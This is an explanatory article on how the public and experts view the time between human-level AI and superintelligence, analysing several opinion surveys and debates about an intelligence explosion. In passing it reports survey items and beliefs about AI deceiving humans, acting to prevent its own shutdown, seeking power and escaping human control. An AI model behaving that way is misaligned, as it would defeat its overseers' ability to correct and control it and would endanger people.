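# Public perception of the distance between human-level AI and superintelligence

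## Human-level AI, superintelligence and the dispute over the gap between them

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most or all intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Many of the largest AI organisations aim to reach human-level AI within the next decade. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow within months, some expect it to take decades, and some think it will never arrive. Pollsters have seldom asked the public about the time between the two.

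### What the terms mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known definition of superintelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives it as any mind that thinks far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify because it is far above human level in only one domain.

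Human-level AI has no equally settled definition. Müller and Bostrom asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used the same phrase more strictly, to mean unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks. People in the field often use the term to mean human-level AI, but survey respondents may not understand it that way.

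Suppose AI is used to search for a new class of antibiotics. A human-level system could fill one ordinary post on the project, reading papers, running the statistics and drafting reports about as well as a person in that job. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so perhaps ten times faster. In the antibiotic search, it would have to produce a decade's output from an entire research field in a year or less.

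Genewein and colleagues place a system that only matches human experts across the board between human-level AI and superintelligence. They also set a higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom does. An AI that outperformed every individual scientist, but not a whole field of scientists working together, could meet Bostrom's definition but not theirs. Two people who expect the same events can therefore report gaps of different lengths if they use different definitions.

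### The gap as a quantity

The gap is the number of years between the arrival of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2033 expects a gap of three years, and so does someone who expects them in 2080 and 2083. A person can therefore expect a short gap and still think both are a long way off. For someone who expects human-level AI but thinks superintelligence will never arrive, there is no finite gap.

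Subtracting the median date for human-level AI from the median date for superintelligence does not necessarily give the gap that a typical respondent expects. For example, three respondents might give the pairs of dates 2030 and 2060, 2040 and 2041, and 2050 and 2052. The median dates are then 2040 for human-level AI and 2052 for superintelligence, which are twelve years apart. But the respondents expect gaps of thirty years, one year and two years, so the median gap is two years.

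### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Most talk of a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence derives from an argument published in 1965 by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking.

1. Suppose that a machine far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Good called such a machine ultraintelligent.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
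3. The ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer of machines than any person, and it can design machines better than those that people design.
4. Those machines are better designers again, and the step repeats.
5. Machine intelligence pulls far ahead of human intelligence. Good's name for this was an intelligence explosion.

Step 1 already assumes something close to superintelligence, so in this form the argument mostly concerns what happens after the gap has closed. In Müller and Bostrom's version, which starts lower, people create a machine of roughly human ability, which creates a more able one, which creates a more able one still. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. Starting lower requires the extra premise that a machine no cleverer than its designers can improve on their work. That is not far-fetched, since human researchers improve AI every year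 and a human-level machine could by definition do most of what they do.

Neither version specifies how fast AI would improve. Most of the modern dispute is about how long each round of improvement would take, which might be a week or ten years, and whether the gains would shrink from one round to the next.

### The case for a short gap

A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, but operators can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned. They can run the copies side by side, speed them up with more hardware and pool their experience. A company with one human-level AI researcher would soon have as many as its computers could run.

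The number of copies that could run would grow quickly even if the system never improved. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software. Better chips contribute a factor of about 1.5 a year, rising investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3. Together these multiply to 11.25, which the researchers round down to ten. At tenfold a year, for every copy that could run today, a thousand could run in three years and ten billion in ten years.

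If the copies do AI research, they may also create a feedback loop in which their work raises the growth rate itself. Under ordinary exponential growth, a quantity doubles at fixed intervals, say every twelve months. With the feedback loop, the intervals would shrink. If the first doubling took twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit within twenty-four months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. No real system reaches infinity, and Genewein and colleagues note that frictions typically bend such curves into an S-shape long before that. It is unknown where the bend would come, and a handful of shrinking doublings might still be enough to take AI from human level to superintelligence.

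Another argument for a smaller gap is that AI abilities are uneven. Current models already beat people at many tasks while failing at others. If human-level AI means competence at nearly everything, a system qualifies only when its weakest skill catches up, and by then its stronger skills may be far above human level. The system would then already have covered much of the distance to superintelligence.

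### The case for a long gap

The simplest objection is that if AI does nine tenths of the work of research instantly and people do the remaining tenth at their old speed, research goes only ten times faster, however able the AI becomes. Similarly, OpenAI (2026) wrote of its own staff in *Research acceleration* that as automation proceeds, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. It also named computing power as a constraint. New ideas for training a model have to be tested on expensive chips, and ten thousand extra virtual researchers would have to share them.

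Data may also run short because the supply of good human writing is finite, although Genewein and colleagues think that training on material from simulations and from AI systems' own activity could get around the problem fairly smoothly. Physical work is harder to speed up. A chip factory takes years to build, and a trial of a new antibiotic has to run for as long as patients take to respond. Because superintelligence means outperforming humans in nearly every field, slow fields could delay it even after AI had advanced rapidly in mathematics or programming.

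Naam (2026) raises the deeper worry of diminishing returns in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, arguing that ideas get harder to find as a field advances. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. In the simplest model, the loop sustains itself if each gain in AI leads, through faster research, to another gain at least as large. On that reading, a gain today leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large, so successive gains shrink toward zero. Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, still expects very rapid progress and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

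Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, warned in 2026 against assuming that automating tasks will speed up progress, and that faster progress will then lead to an intelligence explosion. Narayanan was commenting on a chart that the AI company Anthropic had published about its own automation. At many software teams, AI already writes nearly all the code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. The software precedent is suggestive, but Narayanan grants that it guarantees nothing, and software firms, unlike AI companies, were not using their product to improve the AI that wrote it.

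How quickly AI could move from human level to superintelligence depends largely on how ability responds to computing power. If effective compute grew tenfold a year and ability rose in proportion, ability would also grow tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability instead needed ten times as much compute as the last, the same growth would raise ability by one step a year. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between accelerating and decelerating forces, and point out that the difference between the two rates is hard to measure early on, when people most want to know it.

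Uneven ability also makes it hard to say when the gap begins. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every *task* and others when machines could take over every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two milestones seem nearly the same. If a change of wording can shift the forecast for human-level AI by about seventy years, any estimate of the time from there to superintelligence is uncertain too.

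### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step jobs) in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. This figure measures effort, and OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not rise as quickly. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and more than half of the successful jobs that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and wrote that it does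 not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

The company followed this on 18 November with a second post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier". Udinmwen (2026) reported the results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The bottleneck argument predicts this kind of unevenness, at least for now.

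Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the laboratory's October safety report on one of its models, reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated, with people still involved. On 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper explained the phrase as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help is much weaker than a loop that runs without people, and a laboratory could rely on it everywhere without a measurable jump in its overall pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have used a fashionable term more loosely in an interview than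 the staff who write safety reports would.

The nonprofit METR, which Anthropic let in as an outside evaluator, estimated that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before, AP (2026) reported in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. If the estimate is right and the doubled pace holds steady, ten years of progress would take five. A gap of months between human-level AI and superintelligence would require the pace to keep rising, and a single doubling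 is not enough to tell whether it will.

### Whether, when and because of what

Survey questions about advanced AI can concern three different beliefs: whether a given level of AI will ever arrive, when it will arrive, and whether human-level AI would itself bring about superintelligence. Answers about one belief are poor evidence about the others.

Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never" when asked for the date of human-level AI but left those answers out of the averages, so the average date reflects only respondents who expected human-level AI to arrive. They also told respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist and asked how likely superintelligence was within two years and within thirty years after it. This question measures the expected gap directly, without specifying what would cause superintelligence to follow. Researchers have tended to consider superintelligence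 unlikely within two years and at least as likely as not within thirty.

Grace and colleagues asked more directly about a possible cause of a short gap. They presented an argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. A respondent could reject it and still expect a short gap, for instance because companies keep buying more chips. Another could be sure that human-level AI will lead to superintelligence but expect the process to take fifty years.

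### Why the public's view could matter

People can agree on when human-level AI will arrive and how dangerous superintelligence would be, but disagree about what a government should do this year because they expect different gaps between the two. Someone who expects a gap of a year or less has reason to want safeguards in place before human-level AI arrives, because a year leaves little time to draft, test and fix rules. If they expected a gap of thirty years, they might think there would be time to legislate after seeing how human-level systems behave.

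People inside the industry already connect speed with urgency. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, arguing that the acceleration was creating new dangers. Laypeople may not reason this way. Many have reasons to want regulation that are unrelated to the gap, such as fraud or job losses, and a person who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still fear human-level AI.

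## Surveys that ask when each level will arrive

In 2023 and 2024, academic researchers in the United States and Sweden and one commercial polling firm asked people when they expected human-level AI and superintelligence to each arrive. None of them asked how long it would take to get from one to the other. Any figure for the gap therefore comes from subtracting one set of dates from the other, which is less reliable than it looks.

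### When Americans expect each level

The earliest dates come from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which tracks how people see AI systems and is run by the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports three rounds of the survey, each with new respondents. Only one round, a supplement, included questions about human-level AI and superintelligence, and 1,099 US adults completed it between May and July 2023. The researchers recruited them through commercial survey panels, matched the sample to census figures for age, gender, ethnicity, income and education, and weighted the answers to correct the remaining imbalances.

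Each question began "If you had to guess, how many years from now" and then named a milestone, which was the first AGI, human-level AI or artificial superintelligence. Respondents could type a number or answer that the milestone had already arrived or never would, but they could not say they were unsure. The median answer was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Counted from the middle of 2023, that puts AGI in 2025 and the other two in 2028. The researchers left "never" answers out of these medians and presumably counted "already arrived" answers as zero years.

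Respondents also had to decide for themselves what the three terms meant. The Sentience Institute says it supplied no definitions because it wanted a baseline of ordinary understanding for later surveys. It takes the medians to mean that the typical American expects AI to become general first, and to reach human-level and superhuman ability shortly afterwards. That describes the medians fairly, but the implied gap before superintelligence depends on the starting point. It is three years from AGI and zero from human-level AI, although specialists often treat AGI and human-level AI as the same thing.

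Two medians of exactly five years may also look like more agreement than there was, because people who are guessing tend to pick round numbers. Suppose 40% of respondents put human-level AI less than five years away, 25% say exactly five and 35% say more, while for superintelligence the shares are 30%, 25% and 45%. Both medians are five years, even though respondents on the whole expect superintelligence later.

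Public First (2023), a British opinion research consultancy, asked a similar question a few weeks before the AIMS supplement began. It polled 2,052 US adults online between 8 and 19 March 2023 and weighted the results by age, gender, race, education and state. Respondents chose from a list of periods when an AI "that is as smart as a human", either a program or a robot, was likely to first appear.

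| Answer | Share of respondents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Has already happened | 28% | 28% |
| 2023–2029 | 14% | 42% |
| 2030–2039 | 14% | 56% |
| 2040–2049 | 7% | 63% |
| 2050–2059 | 6% | 69% |
| 2060 or later | 4% | 73% |
| Never | 9% | |
| Don't know | 17% | |

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) gives two different typical dates for the poll, 2023–2029 in the summary and 2030–2039 in the body. Both are possible readings of the same answers. If "don't know" answers are excluded and "never" counts as later than any date, the median answer falls just inside 2023–2029. If people who think human-level AI already exists are also excluded, the median moves to the 2030s.

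Including "already" answers and excluding "never" answers, as the AIMS researchers did, and also excluding "don't know" answers, gives a median of around 2027, close to the AIMS respondents' 2028. So when the same kinds of answer are counted, the two surveys agree fairly well about human-level AI, despite their different wording and samples.

Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, repeated the question a year later. Castro (2024), in *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse*, reports that the survey polled more than 2,000 US adults in May 2024. The answers had hardly changed. The share expecting human-level AI by the end of the 2030s was 55%, compared with 56% the year before, and 28% again thought it already existed.

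This stability is odd, because 51% of the 2024 respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected, up from 42%. People surprised by fast progress would normally predict earlier dates. Perhaps new products impressed people without seeming like steps toward a humanlike mind. Or perhaps many respondents had no forecast to revise and chose a date only when the pollster asked.

The 2024 poll also asked, for the first time, when an AI would reach at least ten times the human level. Dupont and colleagues write that far fewer respondents thought this had already happened, somewhat more thought it never would, and about half expected it in the 2040s. They almost certainly mean by the end of the 2040s, as their summary says. Public First found that 47% of UK adults expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s, down from 49% a year earlier, and 39% expected AI ten times more intelligent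 by the end of the 2040s.

If the American answers of 2024 were spread within the 2030s as they had been in 2023, half of the sample expected human-level AI by about 2036. About half expected the tenfold level by 2049, roughly thirteen years later. In the American AIMS data from a year earlier, the gap was zero. Some of the difference arises because the polling firm counted everyone, while the AIMS researchers counted only people who had not answered "never". Some of it probably comes from the phrase "ten times".

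The question is similar to one about superintelligence but not equivalent, because respondents could interpret "ten times as intelligent" differently. Nobody has a scale that measures intelligence in multiples. IQ scores rank people against each other and have no true zero, so an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times an IQ of 100. Some respondents might have pictured a machine that thinks as well as a person but ten times as fast, or one that does the work of ten people. Neither would come near the bar that Google DeepMind's researchers set for superintelligence. Others might have taken "ten times" to mean something godlike.

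Twenty-eight percent of respondents thought human-level AI already existed, and far fewer thought AI had reached ten times that level. A sizeable group of Americans must therefore have believed in 2024 that they were living in the gap between the two.

Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025) reports that just over 21% of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade, but this headline figure is hard to compare with earlier results in the series. In 2023, 14% chose 2023–2029 for the arrival of human-level AI, or 42% counting those who thought it had already arrived. The share expecting early arrival therefore fell by half if the 21% includes people who thought AGI was already here, and rose by half if it doesn't. The headline figure also refers to AGI, while the earlier question asked about an AI as smart as a human.

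### What respondents may have had in mind

After its 2023 question about dates, Public First asked which abilities an AI would need before it matched human intelligence, and let respondents choose several answers. The most common answer was holding a conversation (47%), followed by feeling emotions (45%), being creative (43%) and discovering a new scientific idea (40%). In 2024, more than 40% still said it would have to feel emotions.

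These tests lead to very different dates. Someone who requires only conversation may think ChatGPT has already passed, which would help explain the 28%. Someone who requires emotions could say AI had not reached human level even if it surpassed every living scientist. That person might expect what researchers call superintelligence to arrive before human-level AI, or without it, so the gap between the two would be negative or have no starting point.

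The 2024 report describes superintelligence as AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Among Americans, 23% thought that trying to create it was a good idea, and 44% had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to do so. Many of the people who gave a date for AI far beyond the human level had therefore never heard that anyone was trying to build it, so their dates were probably not firm.

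Dupont and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that a highly advanced superintelligent AI came into being within thirty years. 47% thought it likely to seek power for itself, 40% thought it likely to try to destroy human civilisation, and about 30% expected economic growth to accelerate radically. Because the question specified the thirty years, the answers don't show when people expect superintelligence.

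### Why more Swedes expect superintelligence than human-level AI

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports the survey with the best sampling. The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take part between 24 June and 21 October 2024, and received 1,026 completed questionnaires, online or on paper, a response rate of 25.4%. Random selection keeps out people who sign up for surveys as a hobby, but it does not correct for the three quarters who never replied. The researchers warn that people interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

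Respondents first said whether AI would lead to a given development, with no "don't know" option. Those who said yes then chose one of six periods for its arrival, from less than a year to more than twenty years. The development was "computers or robots that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans" for human-level AI and "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control" for superintelligence.

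Only 28.4% expected AI that could do all jobs, the lowest figure for any of the six developments in the survey. Uncontrollable superintelligence did better, with 33.9%. For comparison, 82.6% expected major medical breakthroughs. Adding up the answers period by period gives these running totals:

| Expected within | AI that does all jobs | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7% | 0.3% |
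| 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 years | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| 15 years | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| 20 years | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Ever | 28.4% | 33.9% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

At horizons of up to fifteen years, more people expected all-jobs AI than superintelligence, as one would predict. At twenty years the shares are level. More respondents overall expected superintelligence, and the whole difference comes from those who placed it more than twenty years away, 10.8% of respondents against 5.4% for all-jobs AI. Choosing a distant date may be an easy way to accept that something frightening could happen one day.

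Of the Swedes who expected AI that could do all jobs, only about a fifth thought it was more than twenty years away. For superintelligence, the share was about a third. The study's abstract is therefore misleading when it puts human-level AI more than twenty years away.

If a superintelligence can do everything that people can, anyone who expects it should also expect human-level AI by the same time or earlier. At least 5.5% of respondents, or about fifty people, gave answers inconsistent with this. The true number could be much higher, because the totals don't show how many people answered yes to one question and no to the other. The two questions are next to each other in the published questionnaire, so forgetfulness probably doesn't explain the inconsistency.

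Many of these answers may be consistent, because "all types of jobs" is a strict test that includes plumbing, nursing and roofing as well as accounting. If a machine could reason better than any physicist but couldn't rewire an old house, it would be correct to answer yes to superintelligence and no to all-jobs AI. AI researchers gave much later dates when asked about automating every occupation than when asked about every task. Fors Connolly and colleagues asked a question similar to the one about occupations, and they suspect that the wording also made their respondents more sceptical.

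Only 9% of Americans thought in 2023 that an AI as smart as a human would never arrive, whereas 71.6% of Swedes ruled out AI that does all jobs. The countries differ, and Americans could answer "don't know", while unsure Swedes had to choose yes or no or skip the question. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap of more than sixty points, which suggests that the different descriptions of AI also affected the answers.

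Fear could have raised the figure for superintelligence. The Swedish researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method for sorting respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers, and found three groups. Optimists made up 47% of the sample, and 11% of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence. An ambivalent group made up 42% of the sample, and 65% of them expected it. About 70% of the ambivalent group also expected mass unemployment and a serious deterioration of democracy. The remaining 11% of the sample were sceptical that AI would change much at all. Based on these figures, the ambivalent group contained roughly four fifths of everyone who expected uncontrollable superintelligence.

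The question may have measured general apprehension about AI more than beliefs about what machines will be able to do, but the evidence for this is partly circular because the researchers used the superintelligence answers to form the groups. They left out the all-jobs question because they considered it neither good nor bad, so readers cannot compare how pessimistic its believers were. A person who sincerely expects uncontrollable machines also has good reason to worry about jobs and democracy.

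Taken literally, the words about control should have lowered the figure, because anyone who expected superintelligence to arrive and stay obedient had to answer no. The share expecting superintelligence of any kind would then be at least 33.9%, and its lead over the share expecting all-jobs AI would be even larger. The strictness of the jobs question probably explains most of the reversal, since differences in wording have changed answers about human-level AI so much elsewhere. Fear probably accounts for some of the distant dates.

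The Swedish starting point is too late for measuring the gap, because a machine could do nearly all intellectual work years before a robot could do every manual job.

### From two dates to a gap

The Swedish answers can nevertheless show how people arrive at a figure for the gap, and what goes wrong. The running totals include dates for all-jobs AI from 28.3% of respondents (rounding accounts for the missing tenth of a percentage point). Half of that is about 14.2%. The total within ten years is 13.1%, so the median for this group falls early in the next period, which contains another 6.7%. If the answers in that period are spread evenly, the median is about 11 years.

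Half of those who believe superintelligence will arrive make up 17.0% of respondents. The cumulative share who expect it is 9.5% at ten years and 17.1% at fifteen, so the median estimate among believers is almost exactly 15 years. This median and the one for human-level AI both fall in the questionnaire's 11–15 year period, about four years apart.

That figure combines answers from two different groups, so it does not describe any particular person's expectations. The 11 years come from people who expect all-jobs AI, and the 15 years come from people who expect uncontrollable superintelligence. At least fifty or so people in the second group did not believe in all-jobs AI at all. Even if everyone had answered both questions with a date, subtracting the medians could still overstate the gap, as in the earlier example of three respondents, or understate it, as with the five imaginary respondents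 below.

| Respondent | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Personal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| E | 6 | 30 | 24 |

The median date is five years away for both human-level AI and superintelligence, as in AIMS, so subtracting one median from the other gives a gap of zero. But only C expects the two to arrive together. The five people's individual gaps are 0, 3, 4, 15 and 24 years, with a median of four. Subtracting medians can either overstate or understate the median gap, so there is no simple correction.

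The difference between two medians may not equal the median personal gap, because a median depends only on the middle of a list and sorting the dates separately breaks the link between each person's two answers. Averages avoid this problem. In the example, the average date is 3.6 years away for human-level AI and 12.8 years away for superintelligence, and the difference of 9.2 years equals the average personal gap. However, extreme answers distort averages more than medians. If E put superintelligence 1,000 years away instead of 30, the average gap would rise from 9.2 to about 203 years, while the median gap would stay at four. An answer of "never" can't be included in an average because it isn't a number.

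Among Swedes who dated both all-jobs AI and superintelligence, the correlation between the two dates was 0.70, where 1 means the answers move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. This was the closest link between any two of the six developments. People who expected all-jobs AI late tended to expect superintelligence late as well, but the correlation doesn't measure how far apart they placed the two. It would have been the same if every one of them had put superintelligence thirty years further off. Part of the correlation may also reflect a general habit of choosing late dates, since people who chose them for one development tended to choose them for all, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59 for the other pairs.

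In the Swedish data, believers who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly placed superintelligence somewhat later (a correlation of 0.14) but did not place all-jobs AI any later (0.02). If both results applied to the same people, people who are better informed, or at least more confident, would expect a slightly longer gap. The effect is tiny and the two groups of believers only partly overlap, so this is only a lead for further research.

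Broad answer categories also limit what these surveys can show about the expected gap. A Swede who chose 6–10 years for both developments might have expected a gap of a few weeks or of four years. One who chose 6–10 years for all-jobs AI and 11–15 years for superintelligence might have expected a gap of anywhere from one to nine years. The American polls used whole decades. Even a researcher with every respondent's answers to either survey couldn't tell who expected a takeoff lasting months.

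AIMS is better in this respect because respondents typed in numbers of years and each person answered for every milestone. Anthis and colleagues also published their data and code, so a researcher could subtract each person's date for human-level AI from the same person's date for superintelligence and find the median gap directly. The result would still be affected by respondents' uncertainty about the terms.

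### People who answer "never"

Two more people, F and G, now join the five. Both expect human-level AI in five years and think superintelligence will never arrive. The median date for human-level AI is still five years. If the pollster drops the "never" answers, the median for superintelligence also stays at five years and the median personal gap stays at four. If the pollster keeps them and treats "never" as later than any date, the median for superintelligence rises to twenty years and the median gap rises to fifteen. Subtracting the medians happens to give the right gap in this case.

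If a pollster leaves out the share *n* of the sample that answers "never", the median of the remaining answers is the date by which a share (1 − *n*)/2 of the whole sample expects the event. That share is half if nobody answers "never". In the spring of 2023, one in ten AIMS respondents thought that AI would never be sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as happiness and suffering. If as many ruled out superintelligence in the summer, the published median of five years would be the date by which 45% of the sample expected it, and leaving them out would make little difference. If a third ruled it out, the share would be only 33%.

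The effect is large in Sweden, where the median respondent answered "never" to both questions. Only 14% of respondents expected all-jobs AI within the calculated 11 years, and 17% expected superintelligence within the calculated 15 years. Comparing the two figures mixes a real difference in timing with a difference in how many respondents expect each technology to arrive at all.

A fairer comparison uses the same share of the sample for both levels. About 14% of Swedes expected all-jobs AI within 11 years, and the same share expected superintelligence within about 13, so the gap is two years instead of four. It is still about two years at a share of 20%, but disappears by 23%. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, no calculation is needed because 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.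 Even when the shares are equal, the two groups may not contain the same people, so the gaps individuals expect could be much longer or shorter.

At most 28.4% of the Swedish respondents can have had a gap of definite length in mind, because that is the share who expected AI that does all jobs, and a person must expect both that and superintelligence to have a gap between them. The remaining seven in ten expected either neither development or only superintelligence, so they have no gap to average. A useful report on the gap would give the share of people in each position, and then the spread of personal gaps among those who had one.

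How many people answer "never" also depends on the form of the question. In the main AIMS survey of 2023, 10.0% of respondents chose "never" when the researchers asked how many years away sentient AI was. When they asked the same people whether AI could ever be sentient and allowed "not sure", 23.8% answered no and 38.0% were unsure. Asking how many years away something is partly assumes that it will happen. The difference was much smaller in the 2023 American poll, where 9% chose "never" for an AI as smart as a human and, on the next question, 12% chose the statement that an AI can never be that smart.

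Older adults are also more likely to give answers that a median date leaves out. In the same poll, 16% of Americans aged 65 and over answered "never" and 25% answered "don't know", compared with 5% for each answer among those aged 18 to 24. A median calculated without these answers covers about nine in ten of the youngest adults but only about six in ten of the oldest.

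## A survey that asked whether one level leads quickly to the other

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results of a survey sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The communications firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, contacting them by text message and through a survey panel, and weighted the answers to match the national population. Respondents said when they expected "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, rated how likely the first was to lead to the second, and chose how developers should proceed with each.

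Before this survey, Zhang (2019) had asked Americans whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence, and Public First had asked whether trying to create superintelligence was a good idea. A shorter summary, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), nevertheless presents the survey as the first large one, to the institute's knowledge, on American attitudes to developing expert-level and superhuman AI. The survey's question about whether one level leads quickly to the other is more unusual than questions about whether to develop such AI.

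### What respondents read

The pollster described expert-level AI as systems that work towards complicated goals on their own and match skilled human experts at many kinds of task. Its examples included running a scientific project from start to finish without guidance, diagnosing patients as well as a specialist, carrying out a company's multi-year plans and learning entirely new skills unaided. It defined superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. These systems would make discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers, outmanoeuvre human organisations and design even better AI systems.

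These descriptions fit the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence better than the Swedish ones do, because neither level requires a robot that can do manual work and superhuman AI does not have to escape human control. However, the lower level is a demanding version of human-level AI. It matches skilled experts rather than typical workers, so the gap in this survey leaves out the distance between the two.

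Before rating the step, respondents also read that many AI researchers believe it could happen "within months or even weeks", because expert-level systems could speed up their own improvement. This is the argument for an intelligence explosion, and the description included no counterargument.

### How many expected a quick step

Bryson Gillette writes that few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. The firm's own figures suggest that "few" is too strong.

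Respondents rated the likelihood from 0 to 100, and the firm grouped the ratings into five ranges, from 0–20 to 81–100. It also grouped respondents by their score on a 16-item test of their knowledge of what AI can already do. The chart shows 42% for high scorers, 31% for moderate scorers and 20% for low scorers, which are most likely the shares who put the chance of a quick step at 81 or more.

Evidence for that reading comes from a second question on the same chart, about whether advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies built it without proper safeguards. The chart's figures for this question are 67% for high scorers, 52% for moderate scorers and 30% for low scorers. These groups made up 24%, 61% and 15% of the sample, so the weighted average is about 52%. This matches the firm's statement that half of Americans think such harm very likely. The Future of Life Institute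 reports that two-thirds rated the harm at 61 or above, so the 52% must count only answers in the top range. If the first question's figures cover the same range, they average about 32%.

On this reading, nearly a third of Americans were close to certain of a quick step. Others must have thought it more likely than not, since a rating of 70 also means that. About one respondent in seven chose 61–80 for harm. If as many chose that range for the step, nearly half of the sample thought a quick step likely. The chart's title describes Americans as "less sure" about the step than about harm, which fits the numbers better than "few" does.

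The title also leaves out the word "quickly", which appears in the firm's summary. Someone certain that expert-level AI would lead to superhuman AI, but only after thirty years, should give a high rating if the question was about whether the step would happen and a low one if it was about speed. The summary is more specific than the title, so the question probably mentioned speed.

Some respondents had another reason to give a low rating. In a separate question, 23% thought technical obstacles or governments would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 15% for expert-level AI. People who expect a government to intervene may still believe the technology could move fast. But there are too few of them to explain why about two-thirds of the sample rated the step at 80 or below.

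### Why people who know more about AI expect a quicker step

The difference between high and low scorers is too large to be sampling error, with roughly 480 people in one group and 300 in the other. People who understand current AI may find the argument about self-improvement more convincing, but the test may have measured something besides knowledge.

Two of its items asked whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Bryson Gillette counted "already can" as the correct answer to both, and fewer than half of respondents got either right. Someone who thought of AI as powerful and hard to control would have scored well on those items and would probably find a rapid takeoff plausible too. This can't be the whole explanation, because respondents lost points if they thought AI could feel genuine emotions or run a successful company.

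Careless answers could also have produced part of the pattern. Someone picking numbers from 0 to 100 at random would choose one between 81 and 100 about a fifth of the time, and 20% of low scorers did. Random answers would also lower test scores. Still, 30% of the same group chose the top range for harm, so many of them must have been reading the questions.

Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI, 36% thought superhuman AI would be prevented, compared with 15% of those who did well on the test. In the Swedish survey, people who rated their knowledge highly placed superintelligence slightly later. The two surveys don't contradict each other about whether informed people expect a shorter gap, because one tested knowledge and the Swedish one relied on self-ratings.

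### Two years and five years

When respondents gave dates, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The Future of Life Institute calls superhuman AI "slightly farther off, but still quite soon", while Bryson Gillette writes that its timeline is "much longer".

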